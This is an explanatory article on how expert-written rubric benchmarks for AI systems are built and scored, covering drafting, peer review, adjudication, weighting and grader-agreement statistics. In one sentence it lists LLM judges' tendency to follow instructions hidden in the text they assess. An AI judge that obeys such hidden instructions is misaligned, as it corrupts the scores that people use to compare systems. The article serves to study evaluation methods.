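# Expert-Written Rubric Pipelines for AI Benchmarks: Drafting, Peer Review and Final Adjudication

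## Rubric benchmarks and the roles of author, reviewer and adjudicator

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks have an answer key with one right answer per task, and a short program checks whether the system produced it. Multiple-choice exams, lookup questions and most mathematics problems work this way. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical item that asks for the one material with a certain band gap and density of crystal defects. The answer is gallium nitride.

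A legal memo has no answer key. Two sound memos on the same facts may have hardly a sentence in common and reach opposite conclusions. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, defines an open-text answer as one for which no key can list every acceptable text. For the same reason, German law gives exam candidates the right not to have a solution marked wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. Research reports present the same problem and are longer. Sharma and colleagues collected reports from deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web over many steps and then write up what they found. The reports averaged about 1,800 words for Perplexity's product and 7,500 for Google's.

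### From answer key to rubric

When there is no answer key, an expert can write a single model answer and a program can measure how far a system's text overlaps with it. This works badly. On legal summaries, Nagl reports, experts' scores correlated with the overlap measure ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21, and on a set of case-law analyses the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. A language model that compares the two texts for meaning does better, but a single model answer still represents only one way to solve the problem. In a benchmark of German case solutions, such a model disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that the answer had reached by different reasoning.

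Another way is to ask an expert for one overall mark. This doesn't show why the expert chose that mark, and the result depends heavily on who gives it. When 15 or 16 correctors each graded the same 15 German exam scripts with a model solution but no point scheme, the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

A rubric breaks that overall judgment into parts. In the benchmarks covered here, it is a list of criteria written for one prompt, the task or question given to the AI system. Each criterion is a checkable statement about the answer ("the memo names the limitation period") and has a weight that reflects its importance. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as an invented citation, and subtracts points if the answer contains it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of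 rubrics for language models, lists four properties that distinguish a rubric from a general impression: its criteria are stated in words, organised, independent of one another, and phrased so that different graders can check each one separately. An atomic criterion, the most fine-grained kind, tests exactly one thing, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it, not how well.

Judging item by item makes large omissions harder to see. Chen and colleagues cite work in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges who gave one overall verdict using a detailed rubric did better than judges who went item by item. But Nagl reports that graders of a German mock exam in public law differed less when they had a point scheme, with a spread of 2.94 points compared with 5.25 in the group without one.

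Once the criteria exist, a second language model can check answers against them, replacing the program that used to compare answers with the key. In ResearchRubrics, this LLM judge receives the whole report and one criterion, with instructions to rely only on what the report explicitly contains. It returns one of three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied) with its reasoning and supporting quotations. A rubric of 26 criteria, about the average there, therefore requires 26 verdicts per report, and one pass over the reports of three systems requires 7,779. No panel of experts could repeat that for every new model. The known weaknesses of LLM judges listed by Nagl include drift from one run to the next, a bias toward long answers, and a tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text under assessment. People still set the standard, and because they set it once, before any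 system has answered, any errors in it affect every later score.

### The score

The judge's verdicts become a score by a weighted sum:

score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Negative criteria follow the same rule, so a verdict of 1 means the fault is present.

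Take a memo with a rubric of four criteria. The memo should name the governing statute (+5), deal with the main counter-argument (+3) and recommend a next step (+2), and it should not cite a case that does not exist (−4). Suppose it names the statute, half deals with the counter-argument, recommends nothing and cites an invented case. The score is

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 4 × 1) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.25

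Without the invented case, the memo's score would have been 0.65. Negative weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator, so a perfect answer scores exactly 1 and a bad one can score below zero. A memo containing only the invented case would score −0.4. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for law and finance, uses the same kind of weighted score and clips the average to the range from 0 to 1.

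Removing the half verdict, so that "partly" counts as "not", makes grading stricter on merits but more lenient on faults. In the ICLR version of their paper, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an essay on social media that meets a +5 criterion, misses a +3 criterion and partly shows a −4 fault, sweeping statements about mental health without citations. The essay earns 5 − 2 = 3 points with three verdicts but 5 points with two, because the fault no longer counts. Over the whole benchmark, merits affect scores more than faults do, and Google's agent, the best of the three systems tested, drops from 67.7% to 61.5% without the half verdict.

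A weighted average also lets success on some criteria offset failure on others. In the memo example, an answer that only names the statute scores 0.5, and so does one that misses the statute but meets the two smaller criteria. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues label criteria with weights of 4 and 5, positive or negative, as mandatory and the rest as optional. They point out that an overall score of 60% may hide a dangerous gap in the essentials or only a lack of polish. The formula reflects the distinction between mandatory and optional criteria only through the size of the weights, so a reader has to check the individual verdicts to find out which problem an answer has.

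### Three people, three roles

A rubric score depends on the criteria and their weights, and one person's first draft of these is seldom good enough, so benchmark builders divide the work. For example, three people worked on each prompt and its rubric for ResearchRubrics, a benchmark that the data-labelling company Scale AI released in November 2025. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt.

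Expert 1 proposes the prompt and a set of criteria. Expert 2 reviews the proposal and gives Expert 1 feedback, and they repeat this until Expert 2 approves both the prompt and the rubric. Expert 3, who took no part in that exchange, then does a final review and makes the last changes. These roles are generally called author, peer reviewer and adjudicator. The adjudicator is whoever has final authority over the text, whether one person or a panel.

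The conference version of the paper illustrates the process with the essay on social media. Expert 1's draft contains the criterion "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?", with a weight of +1. After the exchange with Expert 2, the answer has to identify "a few key areas" in which social media has an impact, and the weight is +5. Expert 3 changes this to at least five societal domains, adds examples such as mental health and the economy, and rewrites the prompt to demand evidence for and against in each domain. These "final adjustments" change the standard, since an answer with three well-argued domains would pass the middle version but fail the final one. Nobody reviews Expert 3's changes afterwards. The clumsy first draft looks staged, and the middle version prints one criterion twice, once at +3 and once at −4, which is probably a slip in the figure. Sharma and colleagues do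 not report how many rounds the first two experts needed, or how often the third made substantive changes.

Sharma and colleagues define an expert as a person with a strong STEM background (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who is skilled in designing and evaluating tasks. They state that this does not mean a specialist for each prompt, though participants chose only domains they were familiar with. By the paper's counts, 37 of the 101 prompts concern AI, other sciences or technical documentation. The remaining 64 cover history, business planning, consumer questions, philosophy, creative writing and current events, where a STEM background is not an obvious qualification. This hardly matters for a question about choosing an apartment, but it may matter for one about the causes of a historical conflict, because a historian could expect points that a well-read engineer would not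 think of. Other benchmarks define expertise differently. PRBench, for example, required its legal contributors to have a law degree.

Sharma and colleagues explain that they use three people so that every part of the text gets several reviews. Each role also corrects for something the others cannot easily see. An author reads the intended meaning into a criterion, while a peer reviewer has only the wording to go on. After several rounds of negotiation, the two may have settled on phrasing that makes sense only to them, and an adjudicator reads it fresh.

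ResearchRubrics kept language models out of the drafting because of anchoring, the influence of an existing draft on a reviewer's judgment. People who only check a model's rubric may accept its idea of what matters. This concern is reasonable, and it also applies to human drafts, since Expert 2 and Expert 3 start from someone else's text. Nagl notes that in exam marking, second graders agree more with the first grade when they have seen it. High-stakes exams guard against this by having two graders work independently and an adjudicator resolve their differences. Rubric review in ResearchRubrics is sequential, and the person it calls "independent" took no part in the earlier discussion but saw its result.

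Other benchmarks divide the roles differently. In *RubricBench* (2026), two annotators write separate versions, and a senior reviewer acts as adjudicator, merging them and keeping only the criteria on which both agree. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model writes the first draft and experts develop the criteria. At least one other expert in the same field then reviews them, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model only flags suspect criteria. The author or a peer reviewer decides whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each one, and another reviewer repeats the check, usually over two or three rounds.

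### Writing, reviewing and grading

Reports on these benchmarks use "experts" and "annotators" for people doing three different jobs, so readers can easily mistake a figure about one job for a figure about another.

| Job | What the person works from | What comes out | Who did it in ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | The prompt | Criteria with weights | Expert 1 |
| Reviewing criteria | The prompt and a draft rubric | Approval or changes | Expert 2, then Expert 3 |
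| Grading answers | An answer and the finished rubric | A verdict on each criterion | Nine annotators, and the LLM judges |

The nine annotators graded 303 reports so that Sharma and colleagues could compare the LLM judges with people. High agreement among graders would show that the criteria are clear enough to apply, but not that they are the right criteria, since graders can agree almost perfectly when a clearly worded rubric rewards the wrong things. Conversely, an independent check in PRBench found that experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but experts who applied such criteria to answers agreed with one another much less closely. Nagl asks for separate tests of the rubric, its application to real answers and the whole workflow, because success in one does not imply success in the next.

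### Kappa and macro F1

Two statistics recur wherever researchers compare graders. Suppose two people each decide for 100 criteria whether an answer meets them, and they agree on 80. That may be impressive or not, depending on how often they would have agreed by luck. If both mark 80 of the 100 as met, two people who handed out their marks at random in those proportions would already agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

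kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

Macro F1 measures how closely one grader's verdicts match those of a reference grader. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" marks that the reference grader also gave, and recall is the share of the reference grader's "met" marks that the grader also gave. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". A rare verdict therefore counts as much as a common one, and a grader who marks everything as met cannot score well.

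| Case (100 criteria) | Both say met | Both say not met | They differ | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most criteria met | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Half of criteria met | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In both invented cases, raw agreement is the same and the disagreements split evenly between the two graders. The statistics differ because agreement on the rarer verdict is poor in the first case. A common convention calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these bands are based on opinion and don't adjust for how lopsided the verdicts are.

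Kappa and macro F1 also cannot be compared directly. Akyürek and colleagues computed both for the same pairs of experts grading the same answers, and got a kappa of 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.813. Macro F1 also depends on the number of possible verdicts. The LLM judges in ResearchRubrics reached 0.72 to 0.76 against the human annotators with two verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues take this drop as a sign that partial credit is ambiguous, but some of it comes from the extra option itself, since random guessing among equally common verdicts yields about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

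## Drafting prompts and criteria

The author's draft comes first. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues published the drafting rules, the scale of weights and two sample rubrics, so readers can follow an author's work step by step. Scale AI released the benchmark in November 2025, and the paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. PRBench has 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law, with 19,356 criteria in total. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law.

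### Recruiting authors

The 182 contributors are practising professionals. Those who wrote legal tasks hold a JD (the American law degree) or a foreign equivalent. Those who wrote finance tasks have a Master's degree, the CFA (a professional qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. Scale AI checked their résumés and gave them an internal qualification test, whose content Akyürek and colleagues do not describe. Contributors wrote only on topics within their specialty.

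Degrees and years of experience show that someone knows a field, but not that they can write down in advance what a good answer must contain. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested for that ability separately in *BankerToolBench*, a benchmark of investment banking work. Their 172 contributors needed at least two years in investment banking and had to pass an assessment in which they drafted new criteria and found defects in prompts, criteria and files. They also had a day of rubric training.

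### Choosing the prompt

The experts who write PRBench's prompts submit questions that they or their colleagues would want answered, or that clients have asked them. The person asking is an expert in 74% of the finance prompts and 53% of the legal ones, and a layperson in the rest. In one legal prompt, a defence lawyer in New Hampshire asks for the best strategy before trial for a client charged with felony wiretapping. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed him from the driveway. The client was charged because the video has sound.

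The instructions discourage exam-like or theoretical questions with no real-life consequences. Akyürek and colleagues argue that models have improved quickly on academic tests while the practical returns have stayed modest, so another exam would reveal little about professional use. Exam questions also usually supply every fact the candidate needs, whereas clients leave facts out and may not know which ones matter. PRBench's "Handling Uncertainty" category therefore covers stating assumptions, asking for missing facts and setting out alternative scenarios.

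Rubrics are harder to write for more open prompts. If a question about recording the police doesn't mention a state, two correct answers can contradict each other. The instructions therefore encourage authors to hint at the jurisdiction where it matters, so that the criteria can refer to a particular body of law. In about 30% of tasks, the author adds context by chatting with an open-source model for up to ten turns, and the rubric applies only to the reply to the last message.

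Prompts drawn from experience are also subject to selection bias, since authors tend to remember striking cases and prefer those they know how to assess. PRBench limits this by initially taking its 25 topics from data on how people use chatbots, but authors choose what to write about within each topic. Lau and colleagues went further by surveying 193 people about the work junior bankers routinely do and using the answers to set a target mix of tasks. They then asked each author to recreate a job they had done at their own bank, with a prompt close to the original request.

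### Five rules for criteria

PRBench's first rule is that a criterion must be correct and precise. If a criterion is wrong, every system that gets the point right loses marks.

The criteria must also not overlap, and together they must cover every aspect of a perfect answer. Overlap punishes one mistake twice or rewards one insight twice, while a gap means that good work earns nothing. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has a similar rule that an author can use as a check: an answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones must be a really good answer. Overlap is hard to avoid in practice. PRBench's own sample rubric for the wiretapping case has three criteria, all rated critically important, about the officer's lack of any reasonable expectation that his words were private, and one paragraph of an answer could satisfy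 all three.

Each criterion must be atomic. If it bundles several requirements, the judge has to give all the points or none to an answer that meets only some of them. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect on scores in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. They replaced each bundled criterion worth P points with N separate ones worth P/N each, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. Where the original had required "all of the following", scores on the affected conversations rose by 18.9 percentage points, since partial success now counted. Where it had required "at least one of the following", they fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points, since meeting one requirement no longer earned full marks. The ranking of the six models they compared stayed the same. PRBench's finance sample contains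 both kinds of bundled criterion, giving +10 for stating all of four steps and +7 for naming at least two of six payment tactics.

The rule of objectivity requires each criterion to be clear enough that most readers would agree whether an answer meets it. This matters even more when the judge is an LLM than when it is a person. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judge models matched the majority of three experts in 78 to 84% of cases on whether a research plan addressed the stated requirements, but in only 50 to 66% on whether its execution was clear.

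Finally, a criterion must be self-contained, with all the information a grader needs, because the grader may not know the field. "Cites the leading case" would leave the grader to decide which case that is. The wiretapping rubric names the case, *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals court decision, and includes the year (2011) and page.

### From severity level to number

PRBench weights are whole numbers from −10 to +10, excluding zero. The author first chooses one of six levels, each with its own range, and then chooses a number from that range.

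| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without this, the answer fails to deal with the prompt |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Adds real depth or accuracy, but an acceptable answer could lack it |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Nice to have |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Minor flaw or irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Significant error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
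| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

Two lawyers may agree that an answer is useless unless it names the governing statute, yet give that criterion weights of +6 and +10 because they use the scale differently. If both first choose the label "critically important", their weights should differ by at most two points. Akyürek and colleagues expect choosing a label first to reduce noise and inconsistency, which is plausible, but they report no comparison with experts who went straight to a number. The finance sample shows that the ranges were not binding, as two criteria labelled "important" have weights of +8 and +9. BankerToolBench gives each level a fixed weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10 points, from "nice to have" to "critical".

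Other experts can check whether a rubric's weights reflect what matters. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes asking a panel which criteria are essential and comparing its ranking with the ranking by weight. It also defines failure score retention, the largest share of the score an answer can keep when it misses one essential criterion and meets all the others. Lau and colleagues used a more direct check, in which bankers considered, for every criterion marked critical, whether work that failed it would be unacceptable to send to a client.

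### A criterion rewritten

Suppose a manufacturer's finance director asks what the company should do about a covenant in its bank loan, a condition the borrower must meet. The covenant limits net debt on 31 December to 3.5 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The company forecasts net debt of $18 million and EBITDA of $5 million.

A hurried author might write a single criterion with a weight of +10: "The response shows a good grasp of the covenant problem and gives sensible advice about the bank." It bundles two requirements. "Good" and "sensible" leave the verdict to the grader's taste, and a grader who can't work out the ratio won't know what the problem is. It also ignores anything the company could do apart from talking to the bank. A better draft could look like this:

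| Criterion | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that, on these forecasts, the company will breach the covenant | Critically important | +10 |
| Gives the forecast ratio as 3.6 (18 ÷ 5) | Important | +5 |
| Recommends contacting the bank before 31 December (e.g. to request a waiver or a higher limit) | Critically important | +8 |
| Proposes at least one lawful way to lower the ratio by that date (e.g. new equity, sale of surplus equipment, faster collection from customers) | Important | +5 |
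| Mentions that a breach may also put the company's other loans in default | Slightly important | +2 |
| Recommends reporting figures that the company knows to be false | Critically detrimental | −10 |

The positive weights add up to 30. An answer that only warns of the breach and recommends contacting the bank scores 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60. A second answer gives the ratio, suggests selling equipment and mentions the other loans, but never says that the company will break its covenant or should call the bank. It scores 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40. With equal weights, the useful first answer would score 0.40 and the second 0.60. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one in this way.

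Even with these weights, an answer that meets every other positive criterion but doesn't recommend contacting the bank keeps 22 of 30 points, a failure score retention of 0.73. Five more criteria worth +2 each would raise it to 0.80. Long rubrics dilute essential criteria in this way unless the author gives those criteria more weight or leaves out some of the trivial ones.

PRBench phrases every criterion to test for the presence of something, as the last row of the table does. If that row were instead a positive criterion, such as "does not recommend false figures" worth +10, a blank page would satisfy it and score 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The rubric's author should also avoid adding a second negative criterion for answers that say the company will meet the covenant. Such an answer already loses the 10 points for the breach, and the rule against overlap forbids penalizing the same mistake twice.

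Splitting a criterion can give its topic more weight. The original criterion was worth 10 points and its replacements are worth 30 in total, so in a longer rubric this topic would count three times as much. Dixit and Hosseini avoided this by dividing the old criterion's points among the new ones. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, fixes each category's share of the score in advance, so adding checks to a category does not increase its weight. PRBench has no such limit, so a topic can dominate the score if the author writes many criteria about it.

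### Examples inside criteria

Three criteria in the table above include short examples or a calculation in brackets. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such examples help the LLM judge in ResearchRubrics, where many criteria have a list introduced by "e.g.". They had a language model delete the examples, graded the reports with both versions of the criteria, and compared the judge's verdicts with the human annotators'. Agreement, measured as macro F1, was higher with the examples in every case, by 1.2 to 3.6 points.

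| Reports by | Two verdicts, without → with examples | Three verdicts, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 → 0.724 | 0.523 → 0.559 |
| Google | 0.733 → 0.760 | 0.539 → 0.567 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 → 0.721 | 0.532 → 0.557 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that examples in criteria improve agreement between the judge and human annotators. The gain is consistent, but the experiment removed examples from finished criteria rather than adding them to criteria an expert had written without any. The model that removed the examples was also told to delete lists beginning with "i.e.", which define a term instead of illustrating it, so some of the shortened criteria may have lost part of their meaning. Sharma and colleagues also mention no second round of human grading, so the human grades used in both conditions probably came from annotators who had read the full criteria, while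 the judge saw the full criteria in only one.

Examples can also mislead a judge that treats them as the complete list of right answers. The judge's instructions in ResearchRubrics state that the example lists are correct but not exhaustive. Agreement fell by 15 to 22 points when a model expanded the criteria to around 100 words each, so longer criteria are not necessarily better.

### Writing from experience or from a reference output

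PRBench's experts work from professional experience and do not have to write a model answer. In contrast, *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) includes a human reference output for each of its 1,050 items. The items cover 11 types of task, such as summarising a lawsuit or writing a clinical note, and all items of the same type share one rubric.

The rubric for lawsuit summaries took about 11 hours to design with legal researchers. Its 26 entries are closer to headings than to PRBench's criteria. One is "Filing Date", and others apply only to some cases, such as whether the suit is a class action. The correct content comes from the reference. A model extracts the reference's content under each heading, a model does the same for the answer under test, and a judge compares the two entry by entry. Precision is the share of entries where the reference contains what the answer has,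 recall is the share where the answer contains what the reference has, and F1 combines them as before.

This method saves the author from writing the right date into a new criterion for every lawsuit. It also exposes answers that only look complete. The systems that Ruan and colleagues tested filled in more than 67% of the required entries, but the best average F1 was 26.8% because much of the content was wrong. However, an expert has to write each reference, and an answer can lose precision for including a true detail that the reference lacks. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose only tasks on which several annotators could reasonably agree whether an answer was correct. Choosing the best defence strategy for a man who filmed a police officer would probably not qualify.

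BankerToolBench combines the two approaches. The author recreates a job from experience, does it again with the files and tools available to the AI system, and keeps the result as the expected output. The author then compares it with an AI agent's output and writes the rubric. Doing the work first reminds authors of steps they would otherwise take for granted, and the agent's output shows mistakes no banker would think of. The criteria may fit that one agent's faults too closely, and reviewers have instructions to check for this.

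### Where drafting breaks down

Authors who know how they would solve a problem tend to write criteria for their own solution. The wiretapping rubric rewards answers that recommend dismissing the charge on free-speech grounds. Mentioning pretrial motions or defences, such as suppression of evidence or the right to a speedy trial, counts as critically detrimental. The author presumably saw these as distractions, but another defence lawyer might want suppression as a fallback because the police searched the house without a warrant. A motion to dismiss is also a pretrial motion, so a grader who applies the rubric literally could penalise an answer for recommending the strategy that the rubric rewards.

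Dixit and Hosseini tried to estimate how common such criteria are by having five judge models assess each of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench Professional. For 55.9% of the criteria, a majority of the judges gave a verdict of misaligned or too rigid. This probably overstates the share with real faults, because the verdicts often differed on which criteria were at fault, and the definition includes strict or narrow requirements not stated in the prompt. Experts add unrequested points for good reason, such as a treatment's side effects, and a model without their training may wrongly flag these as too rigid.

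An author can describe the result and accept any sound way to reach it, as the criterion about lowering the ratio does. But this conflicts with the advice to split bundled criteria. If three separate criteria replaced "at least one lawful way", a response with one good solution would get only a third of the points. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what the author intended, and that only clinicians can decide this for their rubrics.

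Unstated professional assumptions are harder to notice, because the author shares them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that omitted a particular citation. Three examiners and three judge models all identified the omission. The official marking rules did not specify what such an answer was worth, and one examiner graded it strictly while the other two placed it in the upper band. Each examiner took the same position on the other contested answers to that question, and a group of 29 raters split along the same line. If one of these examiners wrote a rubric, the weight given to the citation would depend on which examiner wrote it, and that examiner might not know that colleagues disagree.

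Lau and colleagues had the same problem with bankers, who found different flaws in the same piece of work. Committees were slow to agree on criteria, and rubrics for similar tasks "varied haphazardly". The project eventually gave rubric writers target weights for each category, templates for common types of task, and draft criteria from a language model to adapt. Prompts state industry or firm conventions more fully than a real request would, and the judge receives a document on the standards that bankers learn in training. These measures make the rubrics more alike, but a convention missing from the templates is now likely to be missing from every rubric.

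The rule of objectivity also has a drawback. An experienced adviser would value an answer to the finance director that puts the call to the bank first and explains why. Under the rewritten rubric, an answer that buries this advice among twenty other suggestions earns the same points. The criterion "sensible advice" was vague, but it covered the quality of the advice as a whole.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of what people value can be put into written criteria. They collected 317 million real judgments, such as patent decisions, prizes and reader votes, and compared how well a model could predict them from the texts and from scores on written criteria. In law, code, mathematics and journalism, the criteria captured at least 85% of the preference. In humour, creative writing and academic peer review,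 they captured 61 to 85%, and the gaps tended to appear where work was novel, surprising or clearly written. The result for law is encouraging for benchmarks like PRBench, but it rests on patents, comments on regulations and votes on an online forum, not on advice to paying clients. The criteria also came from search algorithms that had access to which texts won, an advantage that an author drafting from experience does not have.

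Clearer wording doesn't necessarily bring judge models' grades closer to human grades. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model split rubrics into atomic parts and clarified clauses without using any human grades. The judge models then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

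## Peer review by a second expert

A peer reviewer receives the draft prompt, its rubric and any task files. The reviewer checks that the prompt is realistic and gives a professional enough information to respond, that each criterion is correct and clear enough to grade, and that the rubric covers what a good answer should contain. Gaps in coverage are the hardest problems to find because the reviewer has no written criterion to examine.

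The rubric for the finance director's covenant question has such a gap. Its six criteria are specific, so a reviewer checking them one by one would probably approve them all. But a lender who read the prompt might first ask how the loan agreement defines EBITDA, since many agreements let borrowers add back one-off costs. With net debt of $18 million, the company needs EBITDA of about $5.14 million (18 ÷ 3.5) to stay within the limit, and it forecasts $5 million. If the agreement lets it add back $143,000 of restructuring costs, there is no breach. A careful adviser would therefore write that the company *may* break its covenant. That answer loses 10 of the 30 points because one criterion requires a definite prediction of a breach.

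The reviewer could fix this by stating in the prompt that the forecast already follows the agreement's definition, which would make the answer easier to grade. Or they could change the rubric to reward answers that bring up the definition, which would keep a difficulty that a real finance director would want an adviser to notice. A reviewer who can edit only the rubric could not make the first fix.

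### Comment, edit or rate

Benchmarks differ in who revises the text after a reviewer finds a fault. In ResearchRubrics, the reviewer comments and the author revises until the reviewer approves. Some university exam committees work similarly. *Knowledge, application and how about competence?*, an article on multiple-choice exams for dental students, describes a committee of subject experts, exam auditors and course coordinators. The committee corrects grammar and formatting itself but returns ambiguous, flawed or irrelevant questions to their authors with suggestions. Only approved questions enter the question bank.

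In PRBench, a second expert edits the rubric directly and gives the author feedback. Direct editing saves a round of correspondence, and the feedback may improve the author's next draft. However, an editor who doesn't know why the author included a requirement may delete it. In the pipeline that Akyürek and colleagues describe, the author doesn't approve the edits, so only later checks can catch the editor's errors.

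Some reviewers only give a rating. *MTBBench* (2025), a benchmark of cancer cases, had its questions and answers checked in several internal rounds and then by ten outside specialists from several countries, who marked each item as good as is, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. On 45 shared items, pairs of specialists agreed 94% of the time on average, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.81. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 68%, so most ratings must have fallen into one category, presumably "good as is". Ratings are quick to give and easy to count, so they suit a final check on finished items. They are less useful on a first draft, where the author needs to know what to change.

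### Answering before reading the answer

A reviewer who has already read the author's answer may accept it because it sounds right. In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues avoided this by making reviewers answer first when they built *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The writer of each question held a PhD in the field or was working towards one, and submitted the question with four options and an explanation of the correct answer. An expert in the same field answered it without seeing the correct answer, then read the explanation and suggested improvements. The writer revised the question, and a second expert answered the new version. Finally, three people with expertise in other fields tried to answer it with full access to the web, to test whether it required a specialist.

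The experts chose the right option 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, although the non-experts spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The gap between the two groups shows that the questions required expertise, but 65% is low for questions with a single correct answer. Some of the experts' wrong answers were mistakes they recognised after seeing the explanation, and discounting these raises their accuracy to 74%. The remaining errors come from both faulty questions and sound ones that were too hard for the reviewer, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

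A second expert can also review an open-ended prompt by writing their own answer to it. For some prompts in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, which tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, one expert wrote the question and an ideal answer. Another expert answered independently, then merged the two answers into the reference on which the rubric's criteria were based. The rubric could therefore include points that the first expert had overlooked, such as the definition of EBITDA. However, the expert who merges the answers also decides which differences matter, and may favour their own answer.

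The drawback is that the task has to be done twice. Repeating a multiple-choice question may take half an hour, but the tasks that *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected from working professionals take seven hours on average and occasionally weeks.

### Five reviews per task

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work an experienced professional produced in response. Reviewers judged, without repeating the work, whether another member of the occupation could do it from the material supplied. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average.

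OpenAI's models first screened each submission for basic problems, such as missing files, a task outside the occupation, or a task that looked like it would take only five minutes. The models could not change a task, and the experts could ignore their comments. A generalist then checked that the task followed the project's requirements. Next, a reviewer from the occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it. A third expert gave feedback and worked with the author until the task met the required standard. The flow chart on the *GDPval* poster shows the author revising the task between reviews.

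Experts graded the AI systems' work by comparing it with the professional's, so these reviews did not have to produce a rubric. They are evidence about reviewing prompts and source material, which apparently remains difficult even with so many readers. After review, the experts who graded the work rated the instructions as well specified for 89.3% of the full set, underspecified (lacking detail that a professional would expect) for 8.4% and overspecified for 2.3%. Patwardhan and colleagues give no such ratings for the first drafts, so we can't work out how many gaps the reviewers closed.

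### A model flags, an expert decides

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* has a review process for individual criteria. Its rubrics for professional questions average 45 criteria, and in a list that long a human reader can easily miss that two criteria far apart reward the same thing.

In the first step, a language model examines every criterion for a fixed set of faults and gives a short reason for each flag. The flags only tell people where to look first. In the second step, an expert, who may be the rubric's author or a peer reviewer, examines each flagged criterion and chooses one of five actions:

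- keep it, if the flag was a false alarm
- modify it to make it clearer or more specific
- split it, if it contains several claims
- merge it with parallel criteria
- delete it, if it is off topic or impossible to verify

In the third step, an independent reviewer runs the model again on the revised rubric and resolves any remaining flags. Rubrics typically needed two or three passes, perhaps in part because repairs can cause new faults. For instance, when a criterion is split in two, one half may duplicate another criterion in the list.

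The faults come from real drafts, shortened here:

| Fault | In the draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two criteria reward naming the same security standard | Keep one |
| Compound | Injected CO₂ counts less as carbon removal because storage may be short and because the injection serves to extract oil and gas | Split into two |
| Parallel | One criterion restricts untrusted devices to viewing, another does the same for unmanaged devices | Merge |
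| Ambiguous | Downloads should be blocked | Specify sensitive documents and non-compliant devices |
| Too broad | The board's structure can limit the chief executive's power | Name the two private investors on the board and how they provide balance |
| Presentation | The answer begins with an introductory paragraph | Delete |
| Repeats the prompt | The board has three members | Delete |
| Arbitrary example | Proposes to raise a programme's success rate from 18% to 35% in five years | Accept any concrete goal with a target and a time frame |

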